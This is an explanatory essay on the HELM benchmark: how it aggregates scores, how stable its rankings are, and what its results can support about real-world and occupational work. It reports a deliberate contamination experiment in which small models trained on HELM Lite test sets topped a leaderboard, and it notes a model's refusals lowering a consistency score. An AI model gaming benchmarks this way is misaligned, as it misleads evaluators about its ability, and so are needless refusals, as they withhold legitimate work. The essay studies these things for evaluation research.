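# HELM and claims about real-world work: what scenario-and-metric reporting can support

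## What HELM is and what a claim about work says

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a framework for testing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University released it in November 2022. HELM includes a large collection of tests, software for running them, and public online leaderboards where anyone can compare models' results. The results form a grid in which each row is a scenario, roughly a use someone might have for a model, and each column is a metric, a number that stands for something people want from the model, such as accuracy. Employers, workers and governments also want to know whether a model can do work that people now do for pay, a question the same grid may appear to answer.

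### Why Stanford built HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as a box that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates text, called the completion. Developers train it on an enormous and varied body of text, and people can then use it for almost any task that involves words. The box is simple to use, but this range of tasks makes it hard to test. A spam filter has one job, so counting its mistakes largely shows how good it is. Before anyone can judge a language model this way, they have to choose which of its many possible jobs to test.

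The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Two models' scores should be comparable if both took the test under the same conditions, but in 2022 they mostly had not. Liang and colleagues went through the published tests of more than 40 models. Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM, two major models of the time, had no datasets in common in the papers that introduced them, and several other models had no public results. Even developers who used the same dataset used it differently. On HellaSwag, a popular test of commonsense sentence completion, some reported scores for models they had trained further on examples of the task, while others had only prompted theirs. Small differences in prompt wording could also move the same model's score on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. A gap between two published scores could therefore come from the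 models or from how their developers had tested them.

HELM selected 16 core scenarios and ran 30 models from 12 organisations on them. This raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models account for the rest. The earlier figure is generous because it counts results that anyone had obtained under any conditions. But it is also low partly because it is a share of HELM's own selection, which includes several scenarios on which nobody had tested any of the models. The increase is good evidence that HELM evaluated the models on a common basis, but it doesn't measure how much of what people do with language models the 16 scenarios cover.

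### The three aims

In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee set out three aims that together make up what they mean by "holistic".

One of HELM's aims is broad coverage, with the gaps stated openly. Earlier benchmarks were collections of datasets. HELM instead started by classifying possible scenarios and metrics, then selected a subset that was practical to test and listed what it had left out. For the first version, the omissions included languages other than English, applications outside the traditional tasks of language research, such as copywriting, and metrics for how people and models work together. Two of these omissions matter a good deal for any claim about work. Copywriting is paid work, and an employee who uses a model will usually ask, read, correct and ask again, whereas HELM's core tests use a single prompt and a single completion.

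The second aim is to measure several things at once. Most earlier benchmarks focused on accuracy and left concerns such as toxic language to separate datasets. HELM has seven categories of metric (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency), and Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric. The additional metrics can show weaknesses that accuracy alone would miss. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the testers altered the questions, for instance by adding typos.

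HELM's third aim is to test models under standard conditions. Every model faced the same scenarios as far as possible, with the same simple prompts, each containing a handful of worked examples. The launch post describes the object under test as "the language model, not a scenario-specific system". This makes comparison between models fair, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate prompting would certainly have produced stronger results, and that a model that does badly under HELM's conditions may do well under others. A firm that puts a model to work builds the kind of specific system that HELM sets aside, with its own instructions, documents and checks. A standard score is therefore better evidence about which of two models is stronger than about how either would perform in a given office.

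HELM's first round took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The commercial models cost about $38,000 in fees, and the open ones used about 19,500 GPU hours.

### From one benchmark to a family, and into maintenance

Other versions soon followed the original benchmark. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) introduced a lighter successor and renamed the 2022 version HELM Classic. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applied the framework to risks such as fraud and harassment. The project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, also links to versions for models that handle images or audio, a medical version called MedHELM, and leaderboards for fields such as finance. Additions continued until late 2025, when Stanford CRFM published a leaderboard for Arabic.

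HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the maintainers will add no new features or leaderboard evaluations, and they no longer actively support research collaborations. The code and existing leaderboards stay available. Volunteers fix significant bugs when they have time and still accept outside code for notable models and scenarios, meaning those widely adopted in industry or academia, published in a peer-reviewed venue, or of strong interest to a particular community. According to the policy, parts of HELM may stop working as outside companies retire old models or change the interfaces that many scenarios depend on.

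In practice, the official leaderboards now cover models only up to the middle of 2026. Anyone who wants to evaluate a later model has to run HELM's tests themselves or use another benchmark that reports results in the same way. HELM's way of reporting is still in use although its active development has ended, and it matters more for claims about work than any one leaderboard does.

### Three kinds of claim

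Suppose a policy analyst at an environmental agency receives a long article about subsidies for home heating. The analyst's manager has to decide by Friday whether the agency should support a bill to extend the subsidies. Someone in the office argues for using a language model.

In the modest version of the case, the claim is that the model summarises the article well. This is a *component claim*, a claim that a model does one bounded operation well. It can be tested fairly directly by giving the model many articles and either comparing its summaries with reference summaries or having people rate them. HELM's core scenarios include tests of this kind on news articles. The scores can still mislead. Bommasani and colleagues found that, for two standard news datasets, human raters preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries that came with the data. Models with extra training on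 those datasets did well on an automatic measure of overlap with the references, but raters judged them worse than models that had only received a prompt. When the metric is sound, though, a component claim goes little beyond what the test has shown.

A colleague might make the stronger claim that the model writes a briefing the manager can use. This is a *work-product claim*, a claim that a model's output could serve as a finished piece of work under stated conditions. A *work product* is what a piece of work leaves for the next person or system to use, including any sources or records they need. The manager's briefing has to address the decision about the bill, which the article may not mention, and it probably has to draw on more than one article. A faithful summary of the wrong article would get full marks as a summary but be useless as a briefing. If the briefing gives a figure for the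 cost of the subsidies, the manager needs to know where it came from, because someone at Friday's meeting may ask.

The stated conditions matter as much as the product. "The manager can use it as it stands" and "the manager can use it once the analyst has spent two hours checking it" are both work-product claims, and a model might satisfy only the second. The claim should also state what the model was given to start from. Finding the right studies is a large part of writing a briefing, and a model that receives them in a folder doesn't have to do that part.

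Knowledge work varies, according to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), both in the actions people perform and in "what artifacts must persist upon completion". To make these details explicit, the paper proposes describing every work benchmark with four fields: the activity it represents, the setting of the test, the work product that the activity requires, and the *evaluated result*, which is the part of the work product that the score covers. For the agency's briefing, the required product would be the whole document with its sources. The evaluated result might be only the accuracy of one paragraph, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell how much of the document was checked.

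The boldest version of the case is that the model can do much of a policy analyst's job. This is an *occupational claim*, a claim about how much of an occupation's work a model can do. Unlike the other two claims, it requires a list of what the job consists of, because "much of" is a proportion and has no clear meaning until the whole is defined.

### How O*NET describes an occupation

Most researchers in this area use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and collects detailed data on 923 of them. It also lists tasks, which are short statements of something people in a job do, and each task belongs to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 tasks in the most recent release, 31.0, from August 2026; research from earlier in the year uses the previous count of 18,796.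 A task is core if it scores at least 67% on relevance and has a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and supplemental otherwise.

Each task is tied to a single occupation, so tasks alone cannot show what different jobs have in common. O*NET therefore groups similar tasks into *detailed work activities* (DWAs), which can recur across occupations. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 of them. According to O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs*, every DWA covers several tasks and a task can fall under more than one DWA, which makes 24,087 links in all, or roughly a dozen per DWA. The DWAs are grouped under 325 intermediate activities, and those under 41 very general ones such as "Getting Information".

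The agency's analyst fits O*NET's occupation *Climate Change Policy Analysts*. The entry has 14 tasks and 12 detailed work activities, and the table lists some of each.

| Part of the work | Tasks in the entry (shortened) | Detailed work activities in the entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and reading | Gather and review climate-related studies; review existing policies for environmental impacts | Compile environmental or climatological data |
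| Condensing and writing | Distil research findings for legislators and agencies; prepare reports, memoranda, briefs and testimonies | Prepare research or technical reports on environmental issues |
| Advising | Make legislative recommendations; propose new or modified policies | Advise others on matters of public policy |
| Dealing with people | Present information at meetings; defend research proposals; promote initiatives with government groups | Promote environmental sustainability or conservation initiatives |

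(The grouping in the left-hand column is for convenience and is not O*NET's.)

Summarising an article is part of one of these tasks, distilling research findings to inform legislators and regulators. The manager's briefing falls under another, preparing reports and memoranda. If a model wrote usable briefings every time, there would be a strong case that it could do part of one of the fourteen tasks, and it would probably help with several others. To conclude that it could do "much of the job", we would also need to know how much of an analyst's week each task takes and how much depends on it, which a count of tasks doesn't show. O*NET's ratings of tasks' importance, relevance and frequency help somewhat.

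The same entry has survey answers about working conditions that make the job hard to test with written questions. Of the analysts who responded, 77% have face-to-face discussions every day and 64% are on the telephone every day. Just over half (52%) said they had "some freedom" to decide their own tasks, priorities and goals. A benchmark item comes with the task already chosen, so it doesn't test whether this analyst would notice that the heating bill needs a briefing, which is part of the job.

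Researchers have still built benchmarks on O*NET, including two of HELM's lead authors, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, sorts test questions by O*NET activity and occupation and reports how well each model answers them. Wan and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the tasks in benchmarks and the tasks in the economy is a central reason why models' abilities look so clear while their economic effects do not. If they are right, drawing scenarios from real occupations should bring scores closer to claims about work. It would still not show whether a high-scoring answer is a briefing the manager could take into Friday's meeting, or whether enough such answers add up to a share of the analyst's job. The question is whether results reported by scenario and metric can ever support those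 two larger claims, and what other evidence they would need.

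## How HELM combines scores, and what the averages leave out

A HELM leaderboard ranks models from best to worst, so its developers must combine each model's many scores into one number. They have used two methods since 2022. Both are reasonable ways to rank models, but neither shows how often a model would produce a flawless piece of work.

### Mean win rate

HELM Classic and HELM Lite rank models by *mean win rate*. On any one scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. Its mean win rate is the average of those shares over all the scenarios:

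*mean win rate = average, over scenarios, of (models beaten ÷ other models on the leaderboard)*

Consider a hypothetical leaderboard with two scenarios and two models, A and B. A scores 0.90 on the first scenario and 0.60 on the second, and B scores 0.80 and 0.70. Each model beats the other on one scenario, so they tie with a mean win rate of 0.50. A third model, C, joins with scores of 0.70 and 0.65. On the first scenario, A beats both of the others and B beats only C. On the second, B beats both of the others and A comes last. Although neither A's nor B's answers have changed, B's mean win rate is now 0.75 and A's is still 0.50.

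| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Mean win rate before C joins | Mean win rate after C joins | Plain mean of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | – | 0.25 | 0.675 |

B beats C on both scenarios, but A beats C on only one. More models like C would widen the gap between A and B. With nine of them on the list, B would have a mean win rate of 0.95 and A would still have 0.50.

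In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues found the same problem on HELM's real leaderboard. The top two models in the version they studied, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was also on the list. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes and the largest tends to be better than the smaller ones at everything. A developer could also cheat by submitting many near-copies of its own model, each with one wrong sentence per scenario. They don't expect anyone to do this, but they would prefer a benchmark on which a model can rise only by getting better.

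Two smaller features of the calculation can also change the ranking. HELM Classic averages related datasets into one scenario before comparing models. Two models that each win on two of four datasets are tied, but if the two datasets the first model won are merged into one scenario, it has one win to its rival's two. Mean win rate also skips any scenario where a model has no score. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6 across all three scenarios, but 0.9 if the last score is missing. HELM tests nearly every model on nearly every core scenario, so missing scores are a much smaller risk there than on leaderboards where developers submit their own results.

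### Why HELM moved to a plain mean

The obvious alternative is to average the scores themselves. In the example above, A and B would both average 0.75 whether or not C was on the list.

HELM's developers at first avoided averaging scores across scenarios because different scenarios use different metrics. HELM Lite, from December 2023, scores multiple-choice questions by the share of correct answers, many short answers by F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer), and translations by BLEU-4, another overlap measure on which even the best models score low. Stanford CRFM acknowledged that a simple average would be easier to understand, but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". Mean win rate avoids this problem by counting how often a model beats the others, whatever the scale. In the HELM Lite announcement, CRFM also acknowledged that a mean win rate is meaningful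 only relative to the list of models compared. A model with a 75% win rate could still get most answers wrong.

HELM's newer leaderboards, from HELM Capabilities in March 2025 to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), rank models by mean score instead of mean win rate. Stanford CRFM gave two reasons for the change when it announced HELM Capabilities. Mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and a tiny difference in a scenario score can reverse two models' ranks and count as a whole win. Four of the five scenarios in HELM Capabilities already had scores between 0 and 1. The developers rescale the fifth, WildBench, from its 1-to-10 scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1.

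After this conversion, the scores have the same range, but the same increase still means different things on different benchmarks. An extra 0.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, is 100 more correct answers out of 1,000, while on WildBench it is 0.9 points on a grader's scale.

HELM Long Context, a September 2025 leaderboard for very long inputs, averages five scores, including one for multiple-choice questions about novels and one for summaries of novels. The multiple-choice scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The summary scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary, ranged from 0.110 to 0.176, so the gap between the worst and best summarisers added only 0.013 to the mean. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the best summary score but came eighth of eleven. Ranked by mean win rate on the same published scores, it would have tied at 0.48 with the two models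 just above it. An agency that wants summaries should use the summary scores rather than either average, though overlap was a poor guide to human raters' preferences in HELM's own tests of news summaries.

### What HELM Lite removed

HELM Classic was expensive to run, and HELM Lite cut it down a year later. It covers capabilities only and leaves safety to a separate benchmark. It added scenarios in medicine, law and translation, and removed the following:

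| Removed from HELM Classic | Reason in the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| Altered versions of the questions, which tested robustness and fairness | The simple robustness and fairness metrics correlated well with accuracy |
| Calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right | Many newer models did not reveal the probabilities it needs |
| Two of the three runs, each with a different random choice of worked examples | Individual results would vary more, but the developers hoped that the overall results would stay stable |
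| Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text | It needs the same hidden probabilities and is awkward to compute for long documents |
| Information retrieval | It was very expensive to run |

The reason for dropping the altered questions is the weakest of these for anyone who plans to use a particular model. A strong correlation means that models with high accuracy usually have high robustness too, so leaving out robustness changes a ranking very little, but some accurate models may not be robust. A correlation across 30 models can hide exceptions that a buyer needs to know about, such as the Microsoft and NVIDIA model that lost almost half its accuracy on NarrativeQA when the questions changed slightly.

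HELM Lite also drops calibration, which is a loss. The manager at the environmental agency could do more with a model that is right 85% of the time and flags its doubtful answers than with one that is right 88% of the time and always sounds certain, but HELM Lite would rank the second model higher. The omission was hard to avoid, because the old method of computing calibration required probabilities that companies no longer supplied.

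Better evidence supports cutting the repeated runs. HELM Classic originally ran each question three times, using the same three sets of worked examples throughout. According to Perlitz and colleagues, a fixed number of runs gives more reliable results if each run draws a new question and new worked examples, and more than half of the computing could be cut without making the results less reliable. HELM later reduced the number of runs, but without varying the worked examples between questions. The run settings in Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* specify three sets of worked examples for HELM Classic before version 0.2.4, and one from then on. HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities also use one.

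### HELM Capabilities, and what remains of multi-metric reporting

HELM Capabilities goes further in the same direction. It lists five general capabilities and selects one existing test for each, with a single metric per test. It selects tests based on whether the best models were already close to full marks, how recent the test was, and its quality, judged by its clarity, adoption by other researchers and reproducibility.

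| Capability | Scenario | Typical instance | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | A question with up to ten options | Share correct |
| Reasoning | GPQA | A graduate-level science question | Share correct |
| Instruction following | IFEval | A writing request with rules that a program can check | Share of rules followed |
| Dialogue | WildBench | A real user's request | Average rating from three model judges |
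| Mathematical reasoning | Omni-MATH | An olympiad-style problem | Share correct, according to three model judges |

(An *instance* is a single test item, and a *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output.)

The mean gives each scenario a fifth of the weight, so the weight of a single instance depends on how many others are in its scenario. GPQA has 448 questions and WildBench has 1,000 requests, so one GPQA question counts more than twice as much as one WildBench request. In one WildBench request, which is close to a policy analyst's work, the user wants a table, from credible sources, that compares the growth of the digital economy in Hungary and Indonesia. This request has a weight of one five-thousandth in a model's final score.

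When HELM Capabilities launched with 22 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Gemini came first mainly because of its score on olympiad mathematics. Other models led the remaining four scenarios, including two led by Claude. Claude could have closed the 0.005 gap by solving about 25 more of the 1,000 mathematics problems, so the gap is no reason to prefer Gemini for briefings on heating subsidies.

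Not much remains of HELM's aim of measuring several things at once. HELM Capabilities reports one quality measure per scenario, and safety results are on a separate leaderboard that uses different prompts. According to Stanford CRFM, the software can still compute efficiency, bias and toxicity, and it lets users inspect individual prompts and responses. Users can therefore still get more than one metric for a current model, but they have to run the evaluation themselves.

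This separation also prevents readers from using the published results to calculate how often an output is both accurate and inoffensive. They could check this when HELM Classic measured accuracy and toxicity on the same outputs, but they can't if accuracy comes from one set of prompts and safety from another.

### How stable the scores are

An average is only as reliable as the scores that go into it, and HELM's first round showed that those scores can depend heavily on the prompt. The most extreme case was OPT, a large open model from Meta, on HellaSwag's sentence-completion questions. Liang and colleagues found that OPT scored 79.1% when each possible ending appeared in a separate prompt, but only 30.2% when all the endings appeared together as a multiple-choice question, where guessing would have given about 25%. The multiple-choice score therefore reflected little of OPT's ability to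 identify sensible endings.

HELM's developers were still having trouble with answer formats in 2025. The standard GPQA prompt asks a model to finish with "The correct answer is" and the letter of its choice. Some models put the sentence in bold, some wrapped it in mathematical notation, and others added the text of the answer after the letter. The standard program for reading answers missed these, so the developers rewrote it. HELM Lite was deliberately strict about format and sometimes penalised models that gave the right answer in the wrong form. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 on HELM Lite because it was worse at following the instructions. Stanford CRFM defended the strictness by saying that format matters when another program will read the output, but conceded that it is irrelevant when the reader is a person. Most of those lost marks would therefore not matter to a manager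 reading a briefing.

Different testers can also get different results on nominally the same test. On MMLU-Pro, Stanford CRFM scored Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 72B at 0.553. Another public leaderboard reported 0.514, and the benchmark's own leaderboard listed both 0.716 and a self-reported 0.581. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on HELM Capabilities. The scores may differ partly because HELM tested a compressed version of the model.

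Even with the prompts and models fixed, the top-ranked model might depend on which scenarios the benchmark includes. Perlitz and colleagues tested this with a measure they call Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), which is high when another equally sensible choice would have given much the same result. They took the scores of 37 models on HELM Classic and drew 16 scenarios at random from its 16, allowing repeats, so that each draw left out some scenarios and counted others more than once. They repeated this 1,000 times, compared each new ranking with the original, and reported the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for how well the two agreed.

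A different selection of scenarios would quite likely have changed the ranking, the scores and the winner. The choice of questions within each scenario mattered much less, and a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as all of them. Neighbouring models often swapped places even with every question included, though models two places apart rarely did. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that for HELM as it stood, "discussing the top model is pointless". Counting each dataset separately, instead of grouping datasets into scenarios, reduced how often leading pairs swapped places from 22% to 14%.

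This analysis assumes that HELM's scenarios are like a random draw from a larger pool of equally good scenarios. The paper acknowledges that the assumption would fail if the scenarios covered every known capability or followed a theory of what to include. The assumption still matters for claims about work, because an employer's task is almost always a scenario that HELM did not include. If rankings change when HELM's own scenarios are reshuffled, they may well change again for the employer's task. Adding more questions to the existing scenarios would not help much.

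More recent models are also hard to separate. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) compares fifteen leading models of 2025 on HELM Capabilities, a total of 105 pairs. Across the HELM benchmarks, it could certify which model was better for 55 to 88 pairs when each pair was considered separately, and for 36 to 73 when all the statements had to hold together. A leaderboard makes all its comparisons at once, so the lower range better indicates how much of its order readers can trust.

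All of these results rest on the assumption that the models had not seen the answers. HELM publishes its test questions so that others can check and repeat its work, but developers can also train on them. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), Hasan, Babar and colleagues deliberately trained small, old models on HELM Lite's test sets. The models all had fewer than 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one experiment, the researchers trained on nine of the ten scenarios and withheld the tenth.

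A 69-million-parameter version of BART then beat the top public leaderboard score on all nine scenarios it had trained on. It got 88.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 80.9%. On the hidden scenario, multiple-choice elementary science questions from OpenbookQA, it got 0%, which is worse than random guessing, while the best real model got 97.2%.

Neither the mean win rate nor the plain mean would have exposed this model. If it beat every rival on nine scenarios and lost to every rival on the tenth, its mean win rate would be 0.90. Its plain mean would be about 0.84, compared with 0.77 for an imaginary model with the best genuine score on every scenario. To notice the problem, a reader would have to look at the one scenario where the model scored zero. The experiment shows that a high average on public questions cannot by itself rule out memorisation,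 but it was a deliberate worst case and is not evidence that any company trained on HELM's tests.

### When one output has to meet every requirement

Even a perfectly stable average for each requirement doesn't show how often finished work meets all of them. Suppose the briefing on heating subsidies must address the bill, get its figures right, give a source for each figure, cover the main objections and fit on two pages. On a benchmark, a model's briefings meet each of these five requirements 90% of the time. The manager wants to know how many briefings meet all five, but can't work that out from the five scores.

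If 100 briefings are scored on five requirements and ten briefings fail each requirement, the average score is 90%, but the number that meet all five depends on how the failures overlap. If the same ten briefings fail every requirement, the other 90 meet all five. If no briefing fails more than one requirement, the failures are spread over 50 briefings and only the other 50 meet all five. If the failures are independent, so that missing one requirement makes missing another neither more nor less likely, the expected share that meet all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

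More generally, the share of outputs that meet every requirement can be no higher than the lowest success rate on any single requirement. It can be as low as 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that sum is over 100%. The range widens as requirements are added. With ten requirements, each met 90% of the time, the share could be anywhere from zero to 90%, and it would be 35% if the failures were independent.

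The pattern of failures also affects how much checking the work needs. Ten unusable briefings among 90 good ones may be easy to spot and throw away. Fifty briefings with one fault each are harder to check, because each looks mostly right and someone has to find the fault, though each might need only a small correction. A claim that the model's briefings are usable "after two hours of checking" depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, and an average doesn't distinguish them.

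HELM does publish what is needed to work out some of these joint rates, because it releases the result for every instance as well as the averages. IFEval is a convenient case, since its requests often contain several rules. One asks for a summary of a Wikipedia article in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. A response that meets the length and the highlighting but includes a comma has followed two rules out of three. HELM records that fraction. *Certified Corruption Budgets* uses the same published outputs but counts a response as right only if it followed every rule, so this response would get nothing. For an employer whose rules are all mandatory, the stricter count is the relevant one. (Neither count checks whether the summary is accurate.)

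This works only when the checks apply to the same output. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and IFEval tests instruction following, but they use different prompts. A model that scores 0.9 on both might still fail to follow instructions more often when a question also requires a lot of knowledge. HELM's results include no outputs that could be used to check this.

A related problem arises when a model has to repeat the same kind of task. The agency would want a sound briefing every week, so it needs to know how consistent the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency for 18 current models. The Google team wrote 136 simple puzzles, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and made four versions of each. Every model answered each version six times. From those answers, the team estimated the chance that a model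 would be right on all four tries at one version, and the chance that it would be right on all 16 tries, four at each of the four versions.

This is a much stricter standard than ordinary accuracy. A model that gets five of its six answers right on one version has 83% accuracy, but the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one version, all correct | Four tries at each of four versions, all correct |
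| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which required every answer to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure. Some of that gap came from Opus refusing to answer. Without those refusals, it would have scored 67.4%.

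Repeating the same question lowered the best models' scores only a little. Most of the drop came from changing the question slightly, and failures on different versions were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting four tries at one version right. If its failures on the four versions were unrelated, it would get all 16 answers right 77.4% of the time. The actual figure was 80.5%, so a model that failed one version of a puzzle was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Repeated tries at the same version were far from independent. Treating all 16 answers as independent, each with a 95.6% chance of being right, would have predicted a success rate of just 49%. The real figure can't be calculated from the single-try score alone, because it depends on how the failures cluster.

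The size of the drop doesn't carry over directly to office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed to solve, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People made mistakes on these puzzles too. Four people each tried the original version of every puzzle once, and 86 of the 136 puzzles (63%) were solved by all four, even though the team had already removed any puzzle that fewer than three of them solved. An employer comparing a model with staff would need to hold both to the same standard of consistency.

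The more recent HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities leaderboards run each instance only once, so their published outputs can show whether one response met several requirements, but not whether the model would meet them again on a later run. HELM Classic partly tested consistency with its robustness metric, which took a model's worst result across several altered versions of each question, but HELM Lite dropped the altered versions.

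## The argument from a benchmark score to a claim about work

Even a stable, carefully averaged score describes only performance on a test. A claim about work needs further assumptions, for instance that the test questions resemble what workers do. Designers of school and employment tests have debated such assumptions since at least the 1950s. They call the issue *validity*, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score.

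### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take because of them. In 1989 he rejected the everyday view that validity is a feature of the questions, and in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) he wrote, "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such."

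The same scores can therefore support one conclusion but not another. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school maths problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

Messick described two main ways an interpretation of a test score can go wrong. The test may leave out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, or something irrelevant to that ability may make it too hard or too easy. Someone who already knows the passage in a reading test has an unfair advantage, as does a model trained on a benchmark's answers. Strict rules about answer format, like HELM Lite's, can put a model at an unfair disadvantage. Messick applied the same standards to work samples and realistic simulations, so a benchmark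 has to meet them even if its tasks come from a real office.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure. Whoever proposes an interpretation writes out every inference between the test answers and the final claim, then checks whether each is plausible. Typical inferences run from the answers to a score, from the score to performance on other questions of the same kind, and from the test to performance outside it. More ambitious claims need more support, but Kane notes that they also tend to be more useful. Shepard (2016) defends this approach against the complaint that modern validity theory is too broad to be practical, on the grounds that writing out the argument shows which claims most need investigating.

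Kane also separates what a score means from what people should do with it. Good evidence that a model understands contracts doesn't establish that a law firm should rely on it, since that also depends on what happens when the model is wrong. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to using the word "validity" for both. Whichever terms are used, a claim that a model can do part of a job is about what the score means and doesn't settle whether anyone should hand over the job.

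### The six premises

Following Kane's procedure, the argument from a HELM-style score to an occupational claim has six premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The score records how the model performed on these instances. To check this, someone has to compare the outputs with the marks they received and look for signs that the model had seen the answers.
2. The performance would recur on other instances and with other prompts. This takes repeated runs, varied wording and fresh questions, as well as an account of how the developers chose the original questions.
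3. The scenario represents an activity that workers perform. Relevant evidence includes O*NET's task lists, records of actual work and the judgement of people in the occupation.
4. The test conditions match the job's closely enough. Someone has to compare the documents, tools, time and help available in each setting. The best evidence would be results from the same model in both.
5. The score checks what the recipient needs. This requires a list of those needs to compare with the metric, and ideally a trial in which recipients try to use outputs that scored well.
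6. The activities tested cover enough of the occupation. This requires a list of the occupation's activities, some way of weighting them, such as the time each takes, and a stated threshold for "enough".

A narrow component claim, such as "the model answers multiple-choice questions about legal texts", needs only the first two premises. A work-product claim needs the first five. An occupational claim needs all six, and the first five must hold for every activity that counts towards the total.

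Strong evidence for one premise can't make up for missing evidence for another. Ten thousand more questions would give a better estimate of how a model does on questions of that kind, but they wouldn't show whether a correct answer is what the recipient needs. Without evidence for every premise, the model may still be able to do the work, but the score isn't a good reason to believe it.

### From a legal quiz to a usable contract

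Suppose an environmental agency needs a contract with a company that will install heat pumps in people's homes. A colleague notices that GPT-4 had the best score on LegalBench when Stanford CRFM launched HELM Lite, and suggests using it to draft the contract. LegalBench has 162 tasks that require legal interpretation. HELM Lite includes five of them, and the model answers by choosing from a list of options.

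The score is probably a fair record of the model's answers. A lawyer could check the marking against HELM's published responses, though strict formatting rules or memorised answers could still have distorted the score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for all benchmarks to publish results for individual questions, partly because a test's validity is hard to discuss without them.

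It is less clear that a model would perform similarly on other legal tasks. Stanford CRFM selected the five tasks "for efficiency". That is a sensible reason to keep a benchmark small, but it doesn't make the five representative of the other 157. Even a random selection could mislead. If a model did badly on a third of the 162 tasks, five chosen at random would miss all of those about 13% of the time.

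Lawyers interpret legal texts, so the scenario is reasonably connected to legal work. The agency would still have to find out whether any of the five tasks concerns contracts. Even if one did, the model would only have to choose "yes" or "no". A typical question might quote a clause that excuses the installer for delays outside its control, then ask whether a strike at a supplier would count.

The conditions are also quite different. In the test, the model receives a question, a few worked examples and the possible answers. Someone drafting the agency's contract has to find out what the agency wants, perhaps adapt an old contract, and later deal with the installer's objections. Some differences might make the test harder than the job. For instance, a law firm might get better results with its own prompts and templates than HELM did with its standard prompts.

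The largest gap is between what the score measures and what the agency needs. The score measures how often the model chose the right option about a text someone else had written, while the agency needs a document that settles who pays for a damaged wall, how long the guarantee lasts and what happens if the installer goes bankrupt. A missing clause may be the most expensive mistake in a draft, and questions about existing clauses can't reveal it. A model might also explain any clause correctly but write two that contradict each other. Evidence that a model can interpret legal text therefore doesn't show that it can draft a usable contract, and contracts are only one of the things a lawyer produces.

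In its HELM Lite announcement, Stanford CRFM warned readers not to over-interpret the rankings. It listed open-ended generation, which would include drafting a contract, among the things the benchmark didn't cover.

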